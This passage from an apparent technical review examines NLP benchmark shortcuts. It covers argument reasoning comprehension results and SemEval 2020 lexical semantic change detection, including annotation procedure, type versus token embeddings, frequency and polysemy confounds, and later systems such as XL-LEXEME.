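| 1 | GIST | 71.2% | 71.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 | blcu_nlp | 60.6% | 64.2% | 46.6% |
| 3 | ECNU | 60.4% | 58.3% | 49.8% |
| 4 | NLITrans | 59.0% | 62.3% | 55.5% |
| 12 | SNU_IDS | 56.5% | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| 16 | TakeLab | 54.1% | 54.1% | 52.3% |

GIST's lead of more than ten points disappeared, and it scored 50.0%, the same as a system that ignores the claim would get. This makes it doubtful that the knowledge about inference Choi and Lee credited for their win helped with the arguments. NLITrans did best on the revised set, but its 55.5% was still far below human performance.

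Zhou and colleagues tested language models that had not been trained on the task's labels. They joined each reason, warrant and claim into one text and took the version with the higher probability as the model's answer. The larger version of BERT scored 47.7% on the original items and 51.7% on the revised set. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was trained on much more text, scored 54.3% and 59.9%. Since a system that ignores the claim can't get past 50% on the revised set, RoBERTa must have learned some connection between claims and warrants without labelled examples.

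RoBERTa did far better after training on the task, averaging 81.5% over five runs on the revised set, as Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021) report in *Shortcutted Commonsense*. Untrained people had averaged 79.8% on the original questions. The researchers found no overlap between the test items and the texts they searched from the model's original training data, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. RoBERTa dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so language models could do well on the revised set fairly early. The gap between RoBERTa's score and BERT's 50.4% may be due as much to the training data as to the model, since BERT also beat chance after training on negated claims.

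Branco and colleagues also tested models with parts of the input removed, and the results kept them from treating the 81.5% as proof of reasoning. RoBERTa's best run scored 83.1% on full items. With only the reason and the warrants, it scored 50.0%, the only score possible. With only the claim and the warrants, it scored 78.5%, so adding the reason, which is supposed to be half of the argument, raised the score by only 4.6 points. They concluded that shortcuts probably remain in the data. They searched for single-word cues with Niven and Kao's measures and found none strong enough to explain the scores, but those measures cover words in the warrants, which the revised set had already balanced.

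It is debatable whether scoring 78.5% without seeing the reason amounts to a shortcut. A person told only that Google is a harmful monopoly would probably choose "all other search engines redirect to Google" over its opposite, by understanding both sentences. This skips part of the task, but it doesn't exploit an accident of the dataset like the position of "not". Testing people on claims and warrants alone would help show how much of the 78.5% can only be explained by a spurious cue.

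Branco and colleagues found further evidence of fragility using a program that replaces words with near-synonyms until the model changes its answer. RoBERTa's accuracy dropped from 83.1% to 47.6%. Because the program searches for failures, this drop exaggerates how often ordinary rewording would cause one. But if the new wording keeps the meaning, a reader who had followed the argument should seldom change their answer.

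## Word meaning change 2020: single word vectors beat models of word senses

Task 1 of SemEval 2020 was about lexical semantic change, or how the meanings of words change over time. It gave teams no labelled examples, unlike the Story Cloze Test and the argument task, where systems could train on such examples and learn any pattern that set the right answers apart. Teams received texts from an earlier and a later period in English, German, Latin and Swedish, and a list of 156 target words. The English periods were 1810–1860 and 1960–2010. Systems had to decide which words had gained or lost a sense in Subtask 1, and rank the words by how much their meaning had changed in Subtask 2.

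The organisers produced the gold labels by sorting individual uses of each word into senses and counting the uses in each sense. The winning systems instead computed one vector per word for each period and measured the distance between the two vectors. Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues (2020) report in *SemEval-2020 Task 1* that 33 teams took part and that most systems that analysed individual uses ranked lower.

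The organisers illustrate the two subtasks with the word "cell". In their example, a sample of early texts uses it 12 times for a chamber, 18 times for a biological cell and never for a phone. In the later sample, the counts are 4, 11 and 18. The new phone sense makes "cell" a changed word in Subtask 1. The decline of the "chamber" sense doesn't count as change in Subtask 1, because the sense survives, but it adds to the degree of change in Subtask 2.

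### Sorting uses into senses

The organisers searched historical dictionaries for words that had changed meaning, and checked 50 uses of each from both periods. They then paired each changed word with a stable one of the same part of speech whose frequency had risen or fallen by a similar amount. They matched frequency as a precaution, because many methods are known to produce higher estimates of meaning change for words whose frequency has changed.

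For English, German and Swedish, they drew up to 100 uses of each target word from each period and mixed them. Annotators, all native speakers, saw two uses at a time and judged how closely related the meanings were:

- 4: identical
- 3: closely related
- 2: distantly related
- 1: unrelated

Annotators could also answer 0 if they couldn't decide. In one English pair, one use was about a father's faith in the "plane" his son would fly, and the other was about the "perspective plane" of a drawing. Annotators did not have to define senses, and they didn't know which period a use came from.

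Two hundred uses form 19,900 pairs, far too many to judge, so the organisers worked in rounds. They started with a tenth of the uses, grouped them, then had annotators compare the remaining uses with the groups found so far. In later rounds, they also sent disagreements to more annotators. They stopped after four rounds and about 100,000 judgements across the four languages, having spent twice their budget.

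The result for each word is a usage graph, a network in which every point is a use and every line between two points carries the median judgement for that pair. An algorithm called correlation clustering then divided the points into groups, which the organisers treated as senses. It first subtracts 2.5 from each judgement, so that 4, 3, 2 and 1 become 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Positive pairs should end up in the same group and negative pairs in different ones. The algorithm looks for the grouping with the smallest loss:

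L = (sum of positive weights between groups) + (sum of negative weights within groups, ignoring the minus sign)

Annotators might compare three uses of a word, A, B and C, and give the pair A and B a 4, B and C a 3, and A and C a 1. These ratings are inconsistent if meanings are either the same or different. Putting all three uses in one group adds a penalty of 1.5, because A and C don't belong together. Separating C from the other two adds a penalty of only 0.5, for splitting B from C, and this is the lowest penalty of any grouping. The algorithm therefore finds two senses, although no annotator said how many there were.

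The groups seem fairly robust to random mistakes. In *DWUG*, a later paper on the same data, Schlechtweg, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2021) replaced a quarter of the English judgements with random ones, and on average more than 80% of the uses still ended up in the right group. When two annotators judged the same pair, they gave the same answer 61–69% of the time and differed by more than one point in under 5% of cases. These checks don't show that the groups match dictionary senses. Whether they match depends partly on placing the dividing line at 2.5.

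### Two labels from one set of counts

Once the uses are in groups, the organisers count how many from each period fall into each group. For "ledning", a Swedish noun that can mean leadership or a wire, the counts for four groups were:

| | Sense 1 | Sense 2 | Sense 3 | Sense 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1790–1830 | 58 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 62 |
| 1895–1903 | 52 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 72 |

A word counts as changed in Subtask 1 if some sense occurs at most k = 2 times in one period and at least n = 5 times in the other. The second sense of "ledning" goes from 0 uses to 14, so the word is labeled 1, for change. The fourth sense also appears only in the later period, but it occurs just once, and the thresholds exclude it because a single use could be a chance find or an annotation error.

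For Subtask 2, the organisers divide each row by its total. This gives the distributions P = (0.935, 0, 0.065, 0) and Q = (0.722, 0.194, 0.069, 0.014). The graded label is the Jensen–Shannon distance between them, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

G = √(½ × KL(P‖M) + ½ × KL(Q‖M))

Here M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of p × log₂(p/m) over all senses. The two KL terms for "ledning" are 0.160 and 0.068. Their average is 0.114, and its square root is 0.34.

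The binary and graded labels can conflict. The German word "Eintagsfliege" means a mayfly or, figuratively, a passing sensation. Its sense counts went from (12, 45, 0, 1) to (85, 6, 1, 1), so its second most common sense became the most common. Its graded label is 0.66, almost twice that of "ledning", but its binary label is 0 because both main senses occur in both periods.

### A different procedure for Latin

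Latin has no native speakers, and annotators in a trial found it hard to compare two passages because they had to translate both. The organisers instead asked them to compare each use with dictionary definitions, on the same four-point scale. The definitions became extra points in the usage graph, and the clustering was otherwise unchanged. Each word had only 30 uses per period, and all but one word had a single annotator.

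The thresholds were also looser, at k = 0 and n = 1, so one use of a sense in one period and none in the other was enough to label a word as changed. This makes false alarms likely. If a sense accounts for 5% of a word's uses in both periods, it will appear in only one of the two 30-use samples about 34% of the time. With 100 uses and the stricter thresholds, a sense this rare would trigger the label about 13% of the time.

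The Latin labels are consistent with this problem. The organisers had chosen roughly equal numbers of changing and stable words, but 26 of the 40 Latin words received the label "change", compared with only 8 of the 31 Swedish words.

### One vector per word or one per use

A type embedding is a single vector for a word, averaged over all its uses in a collection of texts. Most of the successful teams computed theirs using skip-gram with negative sampling, a small neural network from 2013. It learns to predict which words occur near each other, typically within five or ten words, and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts.

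A team trains this network once on the early texts and once on the late ones. *OP-IMS @ DIACR-Ita* (2020) explains that the two sets of vectors are not directly comparable, because training starts from random numbers and the axes of the two spaces needn't correspond. A common remedy, orthogonal Procrustes alignment, finds the rotation W that brings the early vectors x of all shared words as close as possible to their late vectors y, by minimising the sum of ‖Wx − y‖². A rotation preserves the angles between word vectors. Since most words change little, a word whose two vectors still differ considerably after the rotation has probably changed.

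The usual measure of the difference between two vectors u and v is cosine distance, 1 − cos(u, v), where cos(u, v) is the cosine of the angle between them. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

A token embedding is a vector that a language model such as BERT produces for a single use of a word, based on the sentence around it. "Plane" gets one vector in a sentence about pilots and another in a sentence about perspective. Many teams that used token embeddings followed a procedure much like the organisers' own. The team Skurt, for example, sorted each word's vectors into eight groups, counted the uses from each period in each group, and applied the official definitions of binary and graded change.

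Type embeddings discard the information about individual uses, but they can still register a change in the balance of senses. Imagine that a word has two senses with completely different surroundings, and that its type embedding is an exact average of a vector for each sense. Three invented words, with 100 uses per period, would then come out as follows:

| Share of the first sense, early → late | Binary label | Graded label | Cosine distance |
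|---|---|---|---|
| 90% → 50% | no change | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 60% → 40% | no change | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 100% → 95% | change | 0.16 | 0.001 |

Cosine distance ranks the three words in the same order as the graded label without sorting any of their uses by sense, and only the order counts in Subtask 2. In Subtask 1, however, cosine distance is misleading for these words, because the only one that gained a sense has the smallest distance.

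The agreement on order also depends on the two senses being equally distinct in each word. Suppose the first word's senses occur in similar contexts, so that their vectors have a cosine of 0.8 instead of 0. The word's cosine distance then drops from 0.22 to 0.03, which moves it to second place. Its graded label stays at 0.38, because the Jensen–Shannon distance does not depend on how similar the two senses are.

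### The winning systems

UWB, a team from the University of West Bohemia, won Subtask 1. In *UWB at SemEval-2020 Task 1*, Pražák, Přibáň and colleagues (2020) describe treating the early and late texts as two languages and aligning them with a method developed for matching words across languages. They chose this over modelling and grouping individual uses of a word. They then averaged the similarity between early and late vectors across the target words, and labelled a word "changed" if its similarity was below this average.

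They knew that a threshold on a graded score couldn't reproduce the binary labels exactly. After the competition, they applied the best possible threshold for each language to the organisers' own graded labels, and the results matched only 87.6% of the binary labels.

Pömsl and Lyapin (2020) won Subtask 2 under the team name UG_Student_Intern, with the entry described in *CIRCE at SemEval-2020 Task 1*. They used skip-gram vectors and Procrustes alignment, but measured the straight-line distance between vectors instead of the angle. Their rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.527 with the gold order across the four languages, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

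| Team or baseline | Embeddings | Subtask 1: accuracy | Subtask 2: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UWB | type | 68.7% | 0.481 |
| Life-Language | type | 68.6% | 0.218 |
| Jiaxin & Jinan | type | 66.5% | 0.518 |
| UG_Student_Intern | type in Subtask 2 | 63.9% | 0.527 |
| NLP@IDSIA | token | 63.7% | 0.194 |
| Skurt | token | 62.9% | 0.374 |
| Baseline: counts of neighbouring words | – | 61.3% | 0.144 |
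| Baseline: always "no change" | – | 57.6% | – |
| Baseline: change in frequency | – | 43.9% | −0.083 |

The best token-based systems scored 63.7% in Subtask 1 and 0.374 in Subtask 2. Only two of the ten best teams in either subtask used token embeddings alone. Pömsl and Lyapin's entries show the same gap under more controlled conditions. Their BERT-based submission came 69th with a correlation of 0.194, while their combination of both methods came fifth with 0.495.

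UWB's accuracy was not very high for a winning score. The 57.6% baseline understates what a system could get without looking at the texts, because it uses "no change" as the answer even in Latin, where most words had changed. A program given the more common answer for each language could have scored about 65% by always repeating it, and only four teams did better than that. In Swedish, UWB scored 67.7%, while always answering "no change" scored 74.2%, a difference of two words out of 31.

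The comparison between type and token embeddings in Subtask 1 also depends on the scoring method. The organisers chose accuracy because they expected roughly equal numbers of changed and unchanged words. This was wrong for some languages, so they also published the F1 score for finding changed words. On F1, Jiaxin & Jinan led with 0.646, and the token-based Skurt came second with 0.630, just ahead of UWB's 0.629. But F1 is also flawed here, since the frequency baseline came fifth with 0.579 despite labelling every English and Latin word as changed.

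### Why the token-based systems did worse

The result surprised the organisers, particularly in Subtask 1, where the labels depend on telling senses apart, which type embeddings don't do. The organisers offered three explanations, none of which requires a shortcut.

The first explanation was inexperience with BERT, which was less than two years old. Nobody knew whether to average its vectors or cluster them, which layers to use, or which clustering algorithm to choose. The second was that BERT and similar models had already been trained on large collections of other texts, so their vectors might carry information from those texts that hid changes between the two periods. Skip-gram vectors were trained only on the historical texts being compared.

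The third explanation concerned the data. The organisers had shuffled the sentences for copyright reasons, which removed all context beyond a single sentence. They had also replaced each word with its dictionary form, so an English sentence might begin "there be no pleasing any of you". This has little effect on a method that counts neighbouring words, and may even improve its results, because different forms of a word no longer have separate vectors. A language model trained on ordinary sentences is more likely to perform worse. The organisers released the original texts after the competition.

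Kutuzov and Giulianelli (2020), in *UiO-UvA at SemEval-2020 Task 1*, provide some support for the first explanation. After the official evaluation closed, they got the best result on Subtask 2 with token embeddings. One of their most effective methods averaged all the vectors for a word before comparing the periods, which effectively turns token embeddings back into type embeddings. The success of this method suggests that the difficulty lay partly in sorting the uses, not only in BERT's vectors.

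Pömsl and Lyapin's combined system had another problem, possibly a shortcut. They trained BERT to predict which period a sentence came from, hoping it would learn how words had changed. To stop it relying on words found in only one period, they replaced those words with a blank marker. But one period often had more such words than the other, so BERT could have predicted the period from the blanks. It was correct for 82% of English sentences, and the team's formula therefore gave it 64% of the weight in the English ranking. The combined system's correlation for English was 0.247, compared with 0.422 for type embeddings alone. When the team removed the blanks after the competition, the combined system's average rose to 0.545, higher than the winning score.

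### Did the winners exploit word frequency?

As the invented words show, a word's type embedding can move because the balance of its senses has changed, so tracking that movement is another way to measure roughly the same quantity. The winning systems are therefore not shortcut solutions merely because they ignore senses. They would be if their scores came from a proxy that happened to correlate with the labels.

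Word frequency is an obvious candidate for a shortcut. A rare word's vector is learned from few examples, so its early and late versions may differ even if the meaning hasn't changed. The organisers found that systems predicted more change for rare words and for words whose frequency had changed a lot. For some systems, the correlation between predictions and frequency exceeded 0.8. The bias was stronger for type embeddings than for token embeddings.

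However, this bias can only raise a score if frequency also predicts the gold labels, and pairing the words had largely prevented that. In German and Swedish, graded change had zero correlation with change in frequency. Across all four languages, it had almost no correlation with how rare a word was. The frequency baseline scored −0.083 in Subtask 2, so frequency was of little use by itself. The bias therefore probably lowered the type-based systems' scores, except perhaps in Latin, where graded change had a correlation of 0.39 with change in frequency.

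### Did they exploit the number of senses?

The organisers did not control for polysemy, the number of senses a word has. They counted each word's senses in both periods and took the smaller number. This count correlated strongly with graded change in three of the four languages:

| | English | German | Latin | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of senses and graded change | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
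| Winner of Subtask 2 and graded change | 0.422 | 0.725 | 0.412 | 0.547 |

The task paper gives no average for the first row, but it works out to about 0.63. Ranking words by their number of senses, without comparing their meanings in the two periods, would therefore have beaten the winner's 0.527.

No team could have submitted that ranking, because the sense counts came from the same hidden clustering as the labels. This shared origin also explains some of the correlation. A word whose uses all fall into one group has a graded label of exactly 0, but two samples of a word with several senses will rarely contain those senses in the same proportions, even if the word's meaning hasn't changed. With 100 uses per period and no very rare senses, chance alone would give a stable word a graded label of about 0.05 on average if it has two senses, and about 0.11 if it has five. The average label was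 only 0.16 in Swedish and 0.24 in English, so this sampling noise could noticeably affect the ranking.

The number of senses a word has may also have a real connection to change in its meaning. *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016) reported that words with more senses change faster, in all four languages it examined. But the survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018) describes later experiments in which the same pattern appeared under control conditions, which suggests that the measurement method may have produced it. In either case, the number of senses is a proxy in this task, because a word can have many senses and keep them all in the same proportions for two centuries.

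The organisers found that the systems' predictions correlated only moderately with this proxy, the number of senses. The correlation was almost always lower than the one between the number of senses and the gold labels, and it was negative for Latin and some English results.

If a system's predictions are related to the labels only through the number of senses, its expected score is roughly the correlation between its predictions and the sense counts multiplied by the correlation between the sense counts and the labels. In German, sense counts correlate with the labels at 0.73. If the winner's predictions correlated with sense counts no more strongly than that, sense counts could explain a score of at most 0.73 × 0.73, or about 0.53. The winner scored 0.725, so it must have picked up something else about German words. The same calculation gives upper limits of 0.52 for English and 0.56 for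 Swedish. These are slightly above the winner's scores, so the calculation doesn't rule out that sense counts alone explain its results in those languages.

A polysemy baseline would have been more informative than this estimate. Just before the competition, Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde (2020), in *Simulating Lexical Semantic Change from Sense-Annotated Data*, had recommended reporting one baseline for frequency and one for polysemy. They simulated meaning change by splitting a modern collection of sense-labelled texts into two unequal parts. On graded change, ranking words by their number of senses scored 0.349, while actual systems averaged 0.159 and the best reached 0.451. The SemEval task included a frequency baseline but none for polysemy. Sense counts from an ordinary dictionary could have served as one, since they don't depend on the hidden clustering.

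A test set could also break the correlation by pairing words with the same number of senses, just as the organisers had paired words with similar frequency. They recommended this for future work. Without such a test, there is no direct evidence that the winner of Subtask 2 was a shortcut solution, and the German result is evidence against this.

### A threshold that suited the word list

There is a stronger case that UWB's score in Subtask 1 depended on how many of the dataset's target words happened to have changed. Its rule compared each word with the average of all target words, which tends to label roughly half of them as changed. The published precision and recall figures imply that it labelled 71 of the 156 words (46%) as changed, while 67 (43%) actually had.

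That share reflects how the organisers chose the words, not how often words change in general. Pražák and colleagues acknowledge that the nearly even split gave them a small advantage. The rule did worse where the split was less even. In Swedish, only 5 of the 12 words it labelled as changed had changed. If only 50 of 1,000 words had changed, a rule that still labelled 46% as changed would be right at most 59% of the time, while always answering "no change" would be right 95% of the time.

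The choice of rule also affected the ranking considerably. UWB submitted the same aligned vectors with another rule, which compared each word's 100 nearest neighbours in the two periods. That version scored 60.7% and ranked 28th of 186 submissions. Each team could submit up to ten systems, and only its best counted. Teams couldn't tune their systems to the leaderboard because it was hidden, but a team that submitted several rules had more chances to find one that suited the test words.

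### Grammar without meaning

Later work provides something close to a partial-input baseline for Subtask 2. In *Grammatical Profiling for Semantic Change Detection*, Giulianelli, Kutuzov and Pivovarova (2021) recorded only the grammar of a target word, not the words around it. They counted, for example, how often the word was singular or plural and how often it had each case, tense or role in the sentence, then measured change as the cosine distance between the early and late counts.

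The best version had an average correlation of 0.369 with the gold labels, about the same as the best token-based entry in the competition. In Latin, which marks a lot of grammar in its word endings, it reached 0.525, higher than any competition entry. Giulianelli and colleagues tried several versions on the test words, so the best result may slightly overstate the method's performance.

Much of this success may be legitimate, because grammar often changes along with meaning. The English word "lass" became less common in the plural as the sense "sweetheart" gained ground over "young woman". But the program also ranked the German word "Lyzeum", a type of school, as the most changed of all 48 words, although its meaning had not changed. Giulianelli and colleagues attribute this to a sharp change in the word's frequency. Their results show that a system can get a correlation of 0.37 on these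 labels without any direct information about meaning, so a score at that level is weak evidence that a system has distinguished senses.

### What 37 words can show

All of these comparisons rest on small numbers of words. The English test set had 37, so a single word changes the accuracy by 2.7 points. Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, a critique of the benchmark, suggest a standard way to estimate the uncertainty of a correlation r. It converts r to a scale on which errors are roughly normally distributed:

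z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of words. For the Subtask 2 winner's English correlation of 0.422, z is 0.450 and the standard error is 1/√34, or 0.171. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range for z of 0.114 to 0.786, which converts back to a 95% interval of about 0.11 to 0.66 for the correlation. The interval is rough because the method assumes something like a random sample of words, and the organisers chose theirs deliberately.

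The English score could therefore come from a system that barely works or from one that works quite well. NLPCR, a token-based team, had the highest English score in Subtask 2, at 0.436, but its lead of 0.014 is too small to be meaningful with an interval this wide.

Averaging over four languages reduces the uncertainty, but a similar calculation still gives a margin of about 0.12 on either side of the winner's 0.527. The second- and third-placed teams, with 0.518 and 0.503, could easily have finished ahead of it on another set of words. The general advantage of type embeddings is less likely to be luck, because it appeared across many teams. According to *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2021), type embeddings also did better in DIACR-Ita, a 2020 competition on Italian words.

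## Word meaning change after 2020: systems that copy the annotators' judgement

Type embeddings soon lost their lead to systems built on token embeddings, which won a Russian competition in 2021 by a wide margin and a Spanish one in 2022. The strongest of these systems copy the first step of the annotation process, in which people judged how closely two uses of a word are related. But they mostly skip the next step, sorting the uses into senses, even though the official labels depend on it.

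### What BERT's groups had followed

Teams in 2020 couldn't check whether their groups of uses resembled the annotators' groups, because the organisers had not released the annotated uses. Laicher, Kurtyigit and colleagues, whose team included one of the organisers, later had access to these uses for English, German and Swedish. In *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, they grouped the English and German uses by repeatedly merging those with the most similar BERT vectors, until between two and ten groups remained. They compared these groups with the annotators' senses and with features that should be irrelevant, such as the word's exact form, its position in the sentence and the number of proper names nearby.

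Agreement was measured with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree only by chance. BERT processes text in 12 layers, each of which produces a vector for every word. With vectors from the last layer, the English groups scored 0.389 against word form and only 0.116 against the annotators' senses. The German scores were 0.439 and 0.119. With vectors from the first layer, the English groups scored 0.907 against word form, so BERT was separating singulars from plurals almost perfectly. Spelling had a similar effect. "Ackergerät", a German word for farm equipment, often appears as "Ackergeräth" in the older texts, and BERT grouped its uses by whether they had the "h".

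The best repair replaced only the target word with its dictionary form and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. In German, this raised the correlation between the cluster-based ranking and the gold ranking from 0.123 to 0.624. In English, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.205 to 0.168. The German clusters' agreement with the annotators' senses rose only from 0.119 to 0.161, so a system can evidently rank words quite well with clusters that match those senses poorly.

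### Average pairwise distance

Laicher and colleagues got better results without any groups. One method compared a word's average vectors for the two periods, as Kutuzov and Giulianelli had done. The other, average pairwise distance (APD), compares individual uses. It takes uses a from the early period and uses b from the late one, measures the cosine distance d for each pair, and averages the results:

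APD = (sum of d(a, b) over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

One hundred uses per period give 10,000 pairs. Each distance stands in for one annotator's judgement of how related two uses are, but the formula does not represent senses.

The table gives the best result for each language, with the text prepared in three ways.

| Language and method | Original text | Every word in dictionary form | Only target word in dictionary form | 2020 winner |
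|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, APD | 0.571 | 0.493 | 0.547 | 0.422 |
| German, averaged vectors | 0.472 | 0.693 | 0.755 | 0.725 |
| Swedish, APD | 0.280 | 0.368 | 0.602 | 0.547 |

The competition supplied text with every word in its dictionary form, so word form can't be the main reason token-based systems lost in 2020. The unnatural sentences this produced are a more likely cause, as the organisers had already suspected. In all three rows, BERT did better when the rest of the sentence was intact. The Swedish row exaggerates this benefit, because other layers of BERT already scored 0.554 on the original text.

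These scores are also somewhat inflated because they are the best of many combinations tried on the test words. *Lexical Semantic Change Discovery* (Kurtyigit, Park and colleagues, 2021) reports a smaller advantage in German when both kinds of system were tuned. BERT scored 0.738 and type embeddings scored between 0.690 and 0.710.

APD has a weakness that matters here because the 2020 labels correlate with the number of senses a word has. Take the three invented words from the previous section, each with two unrelated senses, and add a fourth that doesn't change. If two uses have a distance of 0 when they share a sense and 1 when they don't, the results are:

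| Share of the first sense, early → late | Graded label | APD |
|---|---|---|
| 90% → 50% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 60% → 40% | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 100% → 95% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 50% → 50% | 0 | 0.50 |

The last word gets the same APD as the first, although its meaning did not change. Half of its pairs combine different senses, and APD does not reflect that this was already true in the early period.

Laicher and colleagues tested how well a system could score using this bias by averaging distances within a single period. This is a partial-input baseline because change can't be observed from one period alone. In Swedish, it scored 0.550 on the early uses and 0.562 on the late ones, not far below the 0.602 for APD across both periods. Its best scores were 0.332 in English and 0.450 in German. Some of APD's success, particularly in Swedish, may therefore come from the number of senses a word has rather than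 from change in its meaning.

### Training on pair judgements

BERT learned to predict missing words, so its vectors reflect many things besides meaning. A more direct approach is to train a model to judge whether a word means the same in two sentences. Word-in-Context datasets provide labelled sentence pairs for this task. A model trained on them can then compare uses of a word from different periods.

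The Russian competition, RuShiftEval, suited this approach well because its organisers had dropped the clustering step. The gold score for each word was the average human judgement over pairs of uses from different periods. The two leading systems were DeepMistake, which had trained on Word-in-Context pairs, and GlossReader, which had learned to match uses of words to dictionary definitions. *XL-LEXEME* (Cassotti, Siciliani and colleagues, 2023) lists their average correlations as 0.791 and 0.802 respectively. UWB, the team that had won Subtask 1 in 2020 with type embeddings, scored 0.417. Both leaders had also trained on annotated Russian data, so their advantage did not come only from token embeddings.

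### The Spanish task

*LSCDiscovery* (Zamora-Reina, Bravo-Marquez and Schlechtweg, 2022) restored the clustering and so tested whether systems trained on pairs could do without it. It compared Spanish texts from 1810–1906 with texts from 1994–2020. Teams had to rank 4,385 words, rather than a short list of targets, by how much their meaning had changed, and they didn't know which 60 would count. To choose the 60, the organisers picked 15 changing words with the help of dictionaries and a linguist, and drew another 85 at random. They then dropped 20 because annotators disagreed too much, and set aside 20 for development.

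Twelve native speakers made about 62,000 judgements on 20 uses of each word from each period. The procedure was otherwise the same as in 2020. One clear case of change is "servidor", which has a graded label of 0.82. It meant "servant" in the old texts and usually means a computer server in the new ones.

In a second phase, the organizers revealed the 60 words and their annotated uses, and teams had to say which words had gained or lost a sense. The score was F1 for the changed words.

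| System | Treatment of uses | Graded ranking | Changed or not (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlossReader | APD | 0.735 | 0.716 |
| DeepMistake | Average probability of same meaning | 0.702 | 0.655 |
| HSE | Groups, then distance between group centres | 0.553 | 0.586 |
| Baseline: type embeddings | None | 0.543 | 0.537 |
| Baseline: grammar only | None | 0.508 | 0.548 |
| Rombek | Groups, then Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.497 | 0.687 |
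| UAlberta | Dictionary sense for each use | – | 0.709 |
| Baseline: always "changed" | None | – | 0.636 |

Rombek's method was the closest in the table to the organisers' own, but it ranked words less well than type embeddings did. The two leading systems relied instead on the correlation between human pair judgements and the graded labels. Zamora-Reina and colleagues averaged the judgements for pairs from different periods, a score called COMPARE, and found that it correlated with the graded labels at 0.92. A system that reproduced every pair judgement could therefore score around 0.92 without identifying word senses. GlossReader's correlation with COMPARE was 0.842, and 0.842 × 0.92 is about 0.77, close to its score of 0.735 on the graded labels.

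COMPARE is much less informative about whether a word has gained or lost a sense, with a correlation of 0.69. Even with the best possible threshold, the human COMPARE scores would give an F1 of 0.81, and the graded labels 0.88. The organisers concluded that systems of this kind have a limit, and that going beyond it might require clustering.

No system came near that limit. GlossReader scored only 0.08 higher than a rule that calls every word "changed". UAlberta, which came second and did assign senses, found all 28 changed words, but its precision implies that it labelled 51 of the 60 words as changed. DeepMistake won an optional contest on words that had gained a sense, with an F1 of 0.591, by resubmitting its answers for "changed" without trying to separate gains from losses.

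Whether skipping the senses counts as a shortcut depends on the subtask. For the ranking, average relatedness across periods at least partly measures change, although it also rises with the number of senses. For gains and losses, average relatedness leaves out the distinction between senses, which is what the subtask is meant to test.

### XL-LEXEME

Cassotti and colleagues applied training on pairs to the 2020 data. Their model, XL-LEXEME, starts from XLM-R, a multilingual language model, and learns from three collections of Word-in-Context pairs. It marks the target word in each sentence and turns each sentence into its own vector. Training then minimises this loss for every pair:

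loss = ½ × [y × δ² + (1 − y) × max(0, 0.5 − δ)²]

Here δ is the cosine distance between the two vectors, and y is 1 if the word has the same meaning in both sentences and 0 otherwise. When the meanings match, only the first term counts, and it shrinks as the vectors move closer together. When they differ, the second term pushes the vectors apart until their distance reaches 0.5, after which the loss is zero.

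To score a word, the team sampled 200 sentences from each period and computed the average pairwise distance (APD), repeating this ten times and averaging the results. None of the training pairs came from the 2020 competition.

| | English | German | Swedish | Latin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL-LEXEME | 0.757 | 0.877 | 0.754 | −0.056 | 0.583 |
| 2020 winner of Subtask 2 | 0.422 | 0.725 | 0.547 | 0.412 | 0.527 |

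The English and German scores are significantly higher than those of the 2020 entries in the comparison. Swedish has only 31 target words, so the lead over the best entries there could still be due to chance.

Part of XL-LEXEME's gain may reflect more human supervision, because it learned from thousands of labelled pairs, while the 2020 entrants had no labelled examples of change. But this kind of supervision clearly suits the task, since XL-LEXEME produced the best rankings in three languages without training on labels for historical change.

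Latin is the exception. Cassotti and colleagues point out that XLM-R was trained on little Latin and that their own training pairs contained none. Periti and Tahmasebi (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change*, suspect that the problem is the Latin labels, because annotators compared uses of a word with definitions instead of with each other. Poor labels can't be the whole explanation, because another system in Cassotti and colleagues' comparison scored 0.565 on the same labels.

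### Copying every step

Periti and Tahmasebi then tested what happens if a model replaces the annotators and the rest of the official procedure stays the same. They replaced each human judgement of a pair of uses with XL-LEXEME's similarity score for that pair. They clustered the resulting graphs with a version of the organisers' algorithm and computed graded change from the clusters. For comparison, they also tried APD and affinity propagation, a different clustering method. All three methods used the annotated uses and a later release of the data, so the scores are not directly comparable with those above.

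| XL-LEXEME with | English | German | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| APD | 0.886 | 0.839 | 0.812 |
| Organisers' procedure | 0.801 | 0.799 | 0.721 |
| Affinity propagation and Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.493 | 0.499 | 0.118 |

The same model did badly with one clustering method and well with the organisers' own, so sorting uses into senses could work. But the organisers' method had an advantage because it had produced the labels and used pairs that people had partly chosen in response to earlier judgements. Even so, APD was slightly better in all three languages, perhaps because it could use every pair of uses instead of only the judged ones.

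The intermediate steps were less accurate than one would expect from the final scores. XL-LEXEME's similarities correlated with the English judgements at 0.626, and GPT-4 reached 0.606. Agreement between the annotators was 0.633 on a different measure, so both models seem fairly close to human level on single pairs. But XL-LEXEME's English groups scored only 0.273 on the adjusted Rand index against the official senses, and GPT-4's scored 0.340. GPT-4 still scored 0.818 on graded change.

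Grouping errors can leave the ranking unchanged. If a system splits one sense into two, but each half has the same share in both periods, the measured change stays the same. A high score on the last step is therefore weak evidence that a system has found the right senses. *The LSCD Benchmark* (2024) provides software to check this by scoring pair judgements, sense groups and change labels separately on the same data.

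### Results from 2024 to 2026

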